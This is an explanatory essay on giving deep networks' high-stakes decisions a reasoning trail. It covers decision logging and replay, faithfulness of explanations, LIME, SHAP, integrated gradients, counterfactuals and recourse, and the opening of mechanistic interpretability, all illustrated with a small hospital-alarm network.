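# Can a deep network's high-stakes decisions be given a reasoning trail?

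## What is recorded when a network decides, and what would count as its reasons

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through several layers of simple arithmetic, using settings that come from examples rather than from a programmer's rules. The inputs may be a patient's blood results, a loan applicant's income and debts, or the pixels of a car's camera image. The output is a score, a category or a piece of text, which people or machines then act on. A computer can save every number in between, but even with that complete record, a doctor or a refused borrower may still have no idea why the network gave its answer. They want a reasoning trail, which is a record of the steps and grounds that led to the decision, in a form that a person can retrieve afterwards and follow.

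People most want a reasoning trail in high-stakes settings, where a mistake does serious harm that is hard to undo, often to someone who had no say in the use of the machine. In a hospital, a network flags a patient as likely to be going into shock, and a doctor has minutes to decide on treatment. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that a clinician may use an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, so a wrong explanation can lead the clinician to rely on the wrong grounds. When a bank's model turns down a loan, United States law requires the lender to send the applicant its "principal reasons". When a car fails to brake for someone crossing the road, nobody has time to read a trail, so it is useful only afterwards, to investigators, engineers and the family.

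### A network small enough to read

Take a hospital alarm with two inputs. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the laboratory found raised lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) and 0 if not. Let $x_2$ be 1 if blood pressure is low and 0 if not. Between input and output sit two "hidden" units, $h_1$ and $h_2$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

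$$\text{score} = h_1 + 2h_2$$

The max operation replaces any negative number with zero. The alarm sounds when the score is at least 2. The multipliers are the network's weights. Each input has a weight of 1 in each hidden unit, and the score gives $h_1$ a weight of 1 and $h_2$ a weight of 2. The $-1$ is an offset that keeps $h_2$ at zero unless both findings are present.

Engineers call one trip from input to output a forward pass. For a patient with both findings, $h_1 = \max(0, 2) = 2$ and $h_2 = \max(0, 1) = 1$, so the score is $2 + 2 \times 1 = 4$ and the alarm sounds. Only four kinds of patient are possible:

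| Raised lactate ($x_1$) | Low blood pressure ($x_2$) | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | silent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | silent |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | silent |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | sounds |

The computation log of a run holds its inputs, weights, internal values and output. For the patient in the last row, it holds the inputs (1, 1), the weights above, $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and a score of 4. The log is complete, so anyone can recompute the score by hand. Anyone can also see the rule from the table: the alarm goes off only when both findings are present.

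The weights in this example are hand-picked, but a real network gets its weights from training. The program starts with arbitrary weights, scores past cases with known outcomes, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over a great many cases. No one writes down "both findings" at any point. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines well enough. After training, researchers also have every weight and every elementary operation, which is in one sense a complete description of the network. But they still cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

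Size is a large part of the problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls a model simulatable if a human can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. The two-input alarm easily meets this definition. A language model with seven billion weights, a modest size, needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A person doing one multiplication a second would need more than two hundred years per token, and after following every step would still be unable to say what the steps did as a whole.

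### Replaying a decision

Storing every internal value of every run fills disks quickly, so it is simpler to save only the input and the model, and recompute the rest if anybody asks for it. This works perfectly for the alarm, but less well than one would expect for large networks.

Language models usually choose each token at random, favoring more probable ones, but engineers can make them always choose the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test under that setting in which the same model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different texts. All the responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

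The cause is that computers round their numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size alters the order in which the chips add numbers. Another user's request arriving at the same moment can therefore change the answer. When the engineers rewrote the low-level routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts matched. The new routines were slower. In a separate test, a workload that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the better of two rewritten versions.

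Hardware can also change a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models on the same questions under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, again with random sampling turned off. For one seven-billion-weight model, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points in a common 16-bit format, and did not vary at all with 32-bit numbers. In one pair of runs that diverged, the first gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. These findings concern generated text, where one changed word can alter everything after it. If a network outputs a single score, its decision would presumably change only when the score is very close to the threshold. *DiFR* (2025) notes that with suitable routines, and with model,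 software and device all held fixed, a checker can re-run the model once and demand exact equality. But those conditions are hard to meet in real services, which tend to mix hardware and software.

A more common failure is probably that somebody changed the system and did not keep the old version. Suppose the hospital raises the alarm's threshold from 2 to 5 in March, and an investigator then re-runs the case of a January patient who had both findings. The score is still 4, but the alarm no longer sounds. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) distinguishes re-execution of saved inputs on the current system from historical replay under the version that governed the original decision. A product name does not identify that version. As *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) explains, a provider can change the model without changing its name, and a fallback service can pass a request to another model when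 the first is down or overloaded. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the record link the approved version to the particular deployment, along with the settings and standing instructions that shaped its output.

A hospital that saves the right things can have a complete log that replays the network's computation exactly. Whether that log contains the network's reasons depends on what the person asking wants to know.

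### Four questions inside one "why"

One way to explain why the alarm sounded for the patient with both findings is to list the steps the network computed: the hidden units came to 2 and 1, the score came to 4, and 4 is more than 2. The log records all of these steps.

Someone else may want to know what caused the output, meaning what made the difference, and the steps alone do not show that. Setting $h_2$ to zero by hand lowers the score to 2, so the alarm still sounds. Setting only $h_1$ to zero gives the same result. Both units were active and both appear in the log, but the alarm stops only if both are set to zero. Removing either input finding, by contrast, lowers the score to 1 and silences the alarm. Whether $h_2$ "caused" the alarm therefore depends on which changes are being compared. The causes also include things that came before the forward pass, such as the training cases that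 produced the weights and whoever chose the threshold.

A hospital ethics board would ask for grounds that would justify the alarm, such as that low blood pressure together with raised lactate is a recognised warning of shock, and that delaying treatment can be fatal. The log contains none of these grounds. If $x_1$ stood for living in a certain postcode, the arithmetic would be the same, but the alarm would be indefensible. Lawyers are used to this gap. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) draws on legal writing about reason-giving to distinguish explaining a decision (identifying the main factors behind it) from justifying it (showing that it was right and just). In credit, "your debts counted most" explains a refusal but doesn't establish whether the lender should have weighed debts that way. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which works through credit scoring,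 emphasises why the data are relevant and how the score is used in the whole procedure, without requiring access to the model's internals.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a good explanation of an accurate model cannot supply the justification by itself. Their subject is science, but the argument also applies to medicine. Accuracy shows that a model's predictions match outcomes, and a correct explanation shows what the model computes. Neither tests how the illness works, so even a perfect score on both leaves open whether the model reaches its answer by anything resembling the disease process. Evidence of that resemblance has to come from physiology or trials. Oh and Jin grant that a good track record gives someone reason to believe the prediction, which is a kind of justification, but one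 that does not depend on the model's internal steps.

Finally, the patient's family will want an explanation, and what counts as a good one depends partly on the listener. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, hold that causes need not involve anybody's knowledge, whereas an explanation depends on context and on what someone is in a position to know. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds that a single input and output can have several satisfactory explanations. A doctor might need to hear "both findings, so repeat the lactate test", while a relative might mostly need to hear that a human looked at the case. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) would include a route to correction and the identity of the person who approved the judgment, and it warns that one kind of explanation does not automatically substitute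 for another.

Philosophers of action draw related distinctions among people's reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates them with Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, the consideration in light of which he acts. The fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing. There is no normative reason, one that would count in favour of the act. A similar case arises when a clerk types another patient's lactate result into the record. The mistaken 1 explains the alarm, but there is no raised lactate to justify it.

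It is unclear what in a network would correspond to a motivating reason. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) treats it as an open question whether accounts of AI should copy motivating reasons or explanatory ones. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) distinguishes mechanistic explanations ("the car stopped because it ran out of gas") from teleological ones, which cite a goal. "It stopped to let the child cross" is teleological, and people watching a machine tend to explain its behavior this way whether or not its log contains anything that corresponds to a goal.

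### Faithful, or only convincing

A bedside screen that displayed "Alarm: lactate is high" would misdescribe the network, since raised lactate alone gives a score of 1 and no alarm, but a nurse would very likely accept the explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplies the standard terms for this problem. It distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, because the judge will act on it.

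People cannot test an explanation's faithfulness by judging whether it looks right. As Jacovi and Goldberg remark, if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation loses information by simplifying and will be inaccurate for some input. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of cases.

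The phrase "true reasoning process" is still rather vague. If we replace the alarm's two hidden units with a single one, $h = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and set the score to $4h$, the alarm still sounds for exactly the same patients. The explanation "it needs both findings" is faithful to both networks, but an explanation that describes two cooperating units is faithful only to the original. Shanklin and colleagues argue that, for this sort of reason, faithfulness is incompletely specified until someone settles what an explanation claims about the model. They prove that three published tests can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. Their argument seems right, and it means that readers learn little from the claim "our explanations are faithful" unless they know which test was used.

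An explanation can be produced after a decision or built into the model. A post-hoc explanation is produced afterward, by a method separate from the computation that made the decision. Familiar types are attributions, which score each input's contribution, and counterfactuals, which state a small change that would have flipped the result. The alternative is to design a model whose own workings a person can read. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) puts the contrast as two questions, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?", and concedes that the border is not sharp. A built-in explanation is not guaranteed to be faithful. Many researchers took attention, a component of language models that weights some words above others, for a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every claim of a built-in explanation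 should face the same tests as a post-hoc method.

There are five competing views on how to get from the log to a reasoning trail, or whether to try. Some researchers would explain decisions from the inputs without examining the network's internals, and others try to trace the internal steps. A third approach, made possible by language models, is to have the model state its reasons in words. A fourth group advocates readable models and would keep opaque networks out of high-stakes work, while a fifth holds that proven performance matters more than reasons. These groups disagree about whether explanations match the computation, whether explanations help the people who receive them, and what law and ethics require of whoever deploys the network.

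## The view that a decision can be explained from its inputs

Some researchers conclude that a useful explanation of a decision need not involve the network's internals, because anyone with access to the model can vary the inputs, run it again and report how the output changes. Suppose a bank uses a model to refuse someone a loan, and she asks what counted against her and what she would have to change to be approved. Both questions are about inputs such as her income and debts, rather than the hidden units that process them.

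Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue for this view from the standpoint of the person affected. An explanation can help her understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it, or show her what to do differently next time. They say none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. They also doubt that the internal logic would be much use to her, because networks in 2017 already had more than ten million weights and people can hold only around seven items in working memory. A statement about one applicant's inputs also reveals comparatively little about a lender's trade secrets.

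The approach also has practical advantages. The same routine works on a neural network, a large collection of decision trees, or a vendor's scoring service that returns only a number, so a bank can replace its model and keep its method of explaining decisions. Each explanation covers one decision and consists of about twenty scores and a sentence or two, so it can be stored in the same database row as the decision.

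Most of the methods date from 2013 to 2017 and are still the ones people use. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the draft names two of these methods, LIME and SHAP, as ways to calculate how much each factor weighed in an individual case, and describes counterfactuals as the other main option. The draft also recounts the case of a Finnish man who asked why an automated system had refused him a loan. He learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish, which was enough to recognise what was wrong with the decision without examining the system's internals.

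### A simple model fitted around one case

A complicated function is often nearly straight close to a single point. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses this fact. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* with the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

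The program begins by describing the case as a set of components, such as symptoms, words or patches of an image, each either present or absent. It creates thousands of variants by switching off components at random and runs the model on every one. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to variants that resemble the original case. In symbols, the explanation for a case $x$ is the simple model $g$ that minimises

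$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $z$ is a variant, $z'$ is the same variant written as a list of which components are present and absent, and $D$ is the distance between the variant and the original case. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly a variant's weight falls with distance. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short, for instance by forbidding more than ten terms.

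The hospital alarm from the previous section has only four possible patients, so we can do the fit by hand. The patient has both findings, $(1,1)$, and a score of 4. Suppose a variant's importance halves for each finding removed. The best-fitting sum is then about

$$g = -0.89 + 2.33\,x_1 + 2.33\,x_2$$

LIME's linear approximation gives 3.78 instead of 4 for the actual patient, and 1.44 instead of 1 for a patient with one finding. LIME would score the two findings equally, at 2.33 each, but these scores depend on the width of the neighbourhood. If all four patients are weighted equally, the coefficients fall to 2, and as the neighbourhood shrinks they rise toward 3. A hospital that stores LIME scores as part of a reasoning trail therefore also has to store the width and the random seed that generated the variants.

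The best evidence for LIME's usefulness comes from a text classifier that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out messages, which would normally satisfy most engineers. LIME's explanations pointed to words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier on ordinary web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%.

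They also deliberately trained a flawed image classifier. Every wolf in its 20 training pictures stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snowy patches, 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may come from taking a second look, but that doesn't easily explain the increase in mentions of snow.

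LIME can also miss the reason for a decision. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of present and absent patches can show that the tone of the whole picture was responsible. If the model's function bends sharply even close to the case, no short weighted sum will fit it well. They suggest measuring the error of the fit and showing it to the user, and it seems sensible to keep that error in the record too.

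### Dividing the score among the inputs

LIME's coefficients need not add up to anything in particular. Someone who wants an account in which every point of the score goes to some input can borrow a rule from cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the model's output. To find an input's share, imagine revealing the inputs to the model one at a time and note how much the output moves when that input arrives. Then average over every possible order of arrival:

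$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs already added, and $v(S)$ is the output when the model is given only those. The fraction is the share of orders in which the inputs in $S$, and no others, come before input $i$.

For the alarm, suppose an input that has not been added counts as 0, so the baseline is a patient with neither finding. If lactate is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and low blood pressure then raises it from 1 to 4, so lactate gets 1 and blood pressure gets 3. In the opposite order, these values swap. Each input therefore averages 2, and the two averages add up to the score of 4.

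Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this rule to a wide audience under the name SHAP. They proved that among explanations that sum scores over inputs, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the model's output; a missing input gets zero; and if a change to the model makes an input matter at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, that input's score does not fall. They also showed that LIME's procedure yields Shapley values with a particular set of weights that forces the fit to be exact when all inputs are present and when none are.

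The proof does not specify what it means for an input to be missing. Most models cannot run with a blank input, so SHAP averages the model's output over values the input might have had, usually drawn from real records. The SHAP values therefore depend on which records are used. If half of all patients have raised lactate and half, independently, have low blood pressure, the average score is 1.5, and the SHAP values for our patient are 1.25 each. These values explain how her score differs from the average, whereas the values of 2 explain how it differs from the score of a patient with neither finding. Both sets are correct, but a stored SHAP value is nearly meaningless without its comparison group.

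To make the averaging manageable, Lundberg and Lee treat the inputs as independent, though they rarely are in real patients or borrowers. The software can then run the model on people who could not exist, such as a pensioner with a teenager's employment history, and include the results in the average. It also samples the groups $S$ rather than using them all, because thirty inputs give more than a billion groups.

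SHAP is now used well beyond tables of numbers. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, applied it to a language model that reads the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases and predicts which articles of the human rights convention are at issue. They retrained the model with a penalty meant to weaken stereotyped associations. Accuracy and measured fairness did not change, but in all five training runs the words that SHAP scored highest became less able to reproduce the prediction on their own. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that auditors must measure fairness directly rather than infer it from how explanations behave.

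### Slopes, paths and heat maps

An image has hundreds of thousands of input values, far too many to switch on and off in groups. But training a network already requires a fast way to compute slopes, and the same routine can find how steeply the output rises or falls with each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to make saliency maps. Near a given image $I_0$, they approximate the score $S_c$ for a class such as "dog" by a weighted sum of pixels:

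$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The size of each entry in $w$ gives the brightness of the corresponding point on the map. For a color image, each point uses the largest value among the three color channels. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network.

A slope describes what a tiny further change in an input would do, which can differ from what the input has contributed so far. At $(1,1)$ the alarm's score rises by 3 for each unit of either $x_1$ or $x_2$. Of this, 1 comes through $h_1$ and 2 through $h_2$, which has a weight of 2 in the score. Multiplying each slope by its input, a common way to turn slopes into attributions, gives 3 and 3. These add up to 6, although the score is 4.

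Slopes can also vanish. Consider a risk score that climbs with lactate and then levels off, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-x)$. At $x = 2$ the score is 1 and the slope is 0, so a saliency map would give lactate no importance, even though the score would be 0 without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function to show what is wrong with plain gradients, and they offer integrated gradients as a repair. Their method starts from a baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and averages the slope along the way:

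$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the alarm, let the baseline be $(0,0)$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. Until they reach one half, their sum is below 1 and $h_2$ stays at zero, so the slope for each input is 1. After that, $h_2$ is active and the slope is 3. The average slope is $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 3 = 2$, so each input gets 2. The attributions now sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, as they always do with this method. For a real network, the software replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference.

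Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the alarm, but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of zero, where the output is 1. Integrated gradients assign all of it to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input throughout the path and so sets the output. Shapley values assign half to each input, because the output is zero if either input is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". A borrower might reasonably be unsettled that the principal reason for her refusal could depend on this choice.

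The baseline is also a choice, and the usual recommendation is an input that carries no signal and gets a score near zero. For object recognition, a black image is a natural candidate. The choice is much less obvious for a medical record, because a blood pressure of zero is itself a sign of extreme danger. A healthy patient's values would make more sense, but someone has to decide who counts as healthy.

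Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network that grades diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina. The attributions clustered on a few small spots that appeared to be lesions. They were positive around the edges and negative inside, which suggested that the network relied on the boundary. A specialist can compare the attributions with the photograph and at least rule out that the grade came from a smudge in the corner.

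Maps of single pixels tend to be hard to read, and a popular alternative works with larger regions. The networks that people most often use for images slide pattern detectors across the picture, and each detector $k$ produces a grid of values, $A^k$, that records how strongly its pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, averages the slope of the class score $y^c$ over each grid to see how much that detector matters. It then adds up the grids in proportion and keeps the positive part:

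$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\!\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for two networks common at the time, laid over the original picture. Grad-CAM reads internal values, so it would not work on a vendor's service that hides them, but its output is still a location in the input. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their map for the label "tiger cat" highlights the cat but leaves unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind of cat.

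### The nearest case with a different outcome

Attributions answer the borrower's question about what counted. For what would have changed the result, Wachter and colleagues propose a counterfactual explanation, such as: "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." To find one, a program holds the model fixed and searches for a new input $x'$ that gets the desired output $y'$ while staying as close as possible to the person's actual input $x$:

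$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term punishes a wrong output and the second punishes distance. Raising $\lambda$ step by step makes the program insist more and more on the output. Everything then depends on what "close" means. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the changes in each variable after dividing by that variable's typical spread:

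$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of people in the data from the median value of variable $k$. A change of £1,000 in income then counts as much smaller than a change of 1,000 in the number of children. This measure also favors answers that change only one or two variables, and such answers are easy to put into a sentence.

Wachter and colleagues showed why the choice of distance measure matters, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test score and race. They looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, one student's counterfactual included an earlier grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the recommended measure, that student's counterfactual changed only the test score, to a plausible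 value. For the two Black students in the sample, however, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the network had learned from the data to depend on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways in which the decision depends on the inputs.

Counterfactuals also help people catch errors in their records. Suppose a clerk types one patient's lactate result into another's file, which sets off an alarm. If she then reads "with normal lactate, the alarm would not have sounded", she knows which entry to check. The European Union's highest court has accepted counterfactual information as one way to explain an automated decision.

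Decisions about images are harder to explain with counterfactuals. The nearest picture that a car's network would have classified differently may differ from the original only in ways too faint to see, and a crash investigator would learn almost nothing from it. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals will not be reliable for images until researchers can better describe which pictures are realistic.

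For the borrower, a realistic change may still be one she cannot make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a decision by altering inputs that are in her power. Age is not in her power. A doctorate is something one can gain but not lose. They restrict the search to a set $A(x)$ of actions open to the person in question and look for the cheapest one that works:

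$$\min_a \;\text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = \text{approve}, \quad a \in A(x)$$

The software lists alternative actions that would change the decision. In an invented example, a refused applicant could cut her credit cards from five to three, reduce her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. If no action works, the software can prove it, typically in under a tenth of a second, so the lender knows that its model gives this person no way to obtain a loan. That guarantee covers linear models, which weigh and add their inputs. Even these models can leave people without recourse, so a readable formula does not solve the problem by itself.

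Advice of this kind can also fail because inputs affect one another. If the applicant uses her savings to pay off her debt, the debt variable improves but the savings variable gets worse. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) points out that earlier methods treated inputs as if a person could change each one independently, and that recommendations can be ineffective when the assumed causal links are wrong. Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignored such links, but argued that an accurate causal model is difficult to build and often unnecessary, particularly for checking records. That seems fair for the clerk with the mistyped lactate value, but not for an applicant who is about to spend her savings following the advice. She also needs the bank to keep the same model until she reapplies.

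Ustun and colleagues note that the actions they list as recourse do not reflect the principal reasons for the prediction. Opening a retirement account may be the easiest way to get approval even if large debts were the main reason for the denial.

### Two alarms with the same scores

Suppose a second hospital uses an alarm with no hidden units. Its score is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and the alarm also sounds when the score is 2 or more. A patient with both findings scores 4 on either alarm.

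| For the patient with both findings | Network with two hidden units | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0,0) | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0,0) | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Gradient times input | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| LIME, importance halving per finding removed | 2.33 and 2.33 | 2 and 2 |
| Alarm if one finding is removed | silent | still sounds |

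The network requires both findings, while the additive model needs only one. If the laboratory reports that the lactate sample was contaminated, the network's alarm no longer has any basis, but the additive model's alarm still stands. A nurse looking at "lactate 2, blood pressure 2" could not tell which model her hospital used. If she read the scores as a formula, she would conclude that low blood pressure alone scores 2 and sounds the alarm, which is false for the network. The scores are guaranteed to add up to the model's output only for the patient they explain.

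Gradient times input and LIME give different numbers for the two alarms, but these would not help her much, because an additive model with steeper weights, $3x_1 + 3x_2$, also gets 3 and 3. The clue is the constant of −0.89 in LIME's full equation, which keeps a single finding below the threshold, but LIME's charts show only how much each component counts.

Counterfactuals distinguish the alarms. The network would have raised no alarm if either lactate or blood pressure had been normal, whereas for the additive model, the nearest case without an alarm is a patient in whom both are normal. A trail that records a few counterfactuals along with the scores is therefore much better than one with the scores alone, and it takes little more storage.

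The scores omit the interaction, the part of the output that appears only when the findings occur together. For the network it is $4 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 2$, and for the additive model it is $4 - 2 - 2 + 0 = 0$. One can compute such terms and add them to the record, but thirty inputs have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so the explanation soon becomes too long to read. Sundararajan and colleagues say in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

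Shapley values and integrated gradients cannot show the intermediate steps, because they depend only on which outputs go with which inputs. Suppose an engineer replaces $h_1$ with two identical units and gives each half the weight. The log now has an extra entry, but the score is the same for every patient, so neither method's attributions change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists this property, called implementation invariance, among the standard requirements for attribution methods and confirms that SHAP meets it. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the requirement on the grounds that credit for an output should not depend on accidents of training. They are surely right in the case of the refused borrower, who has no stake in how many hidden units the bank used.

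The Dutch authority's draft is cautious even about cases like hers. According to PPC Land, it cites a study that found no available technique complete enough for a person to check the decision, and it says organisations may need to add their own context. For networks much larger than the alarm, the scores are also estimates, and researchers have had to test whether the scores reflect what the network used.

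An engineer investigating a crash may want to know whether the car's network failed to detect a pedestrian or detected her and then discounted the detection, because the two faults need different repairs. A list of input scores doesn't show the network's intermediate steps or their order, so two networks with the same outputs would get the same list even if one had the first fault and the other had the second.

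## The view that the network's internal steps can be traced

To learn whether the car's network missed the pedestrian or discounted her, an engineer has to examine what the network computed between receiving the camera image and controlling the brakes. The computation log records this, but only as unlabelled numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, believe they can turn enough of those numbers into named steps for a person to follow. They also believe they can check a step by changing it inside the network and seeing whether the output changes as expected.

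Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised the whole phrase. Input scores can't show which, because the word "Texas" isn't in the input. The researchers found internal values that stood for Texas and replaced them with the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They concluded that the model does take the intermediate step, though it also uses a shortcut.

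### Many concepts in few neurons

The alarm's two hidden units are easy to describe, since one adds up the findings and the other becomes active only when both are present. But a hidden unit in a large network, usually called a neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this partly to superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many neurons.

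For example, a network with two internal values can store three findings by giving each a direction: fever is $(1, 0)$, pregnancy is $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and jaundice is $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The first value is −0.5 for both pregnancy and jaundice, so it can't be named after either. But each finding can be recovered by multiplying the two stored values by the corresponding numbers in its direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative result with zero. For a patient who is pregnant and has neither of the other findings, this gives 0 for fever, 1 for pregnancy and 0 for jaundice. If she also has a fever, fever and pregnancy each come out at 0.5, so the results become less accurate when several findings occur together. The method works well enough as long as most concepts are absent from most inputs.

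Directions like these are internal features, and researchers can search for them without listing the concepts in advance. They can use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's values from a large dictionary of features while keeping nearly all of them at zero for any one input. People then try to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

These features turned out to be awkward for tracing steps. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in 2024 that each one is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own cut-off, like the max operation in the alarm. Tracing one feature's effect on the next through all those cut-offs produces either an enormous circuit or one that mixes up what is true of this input with what is true in general. They explored transcoders as an alternative. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's values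 from those same values, whereas a transcoder predicts the layer's output from its input, using a wide set of mostly inactive features. These features then replace the layer's own computation, and the connections between them are direct.

### From one prompt to a graph

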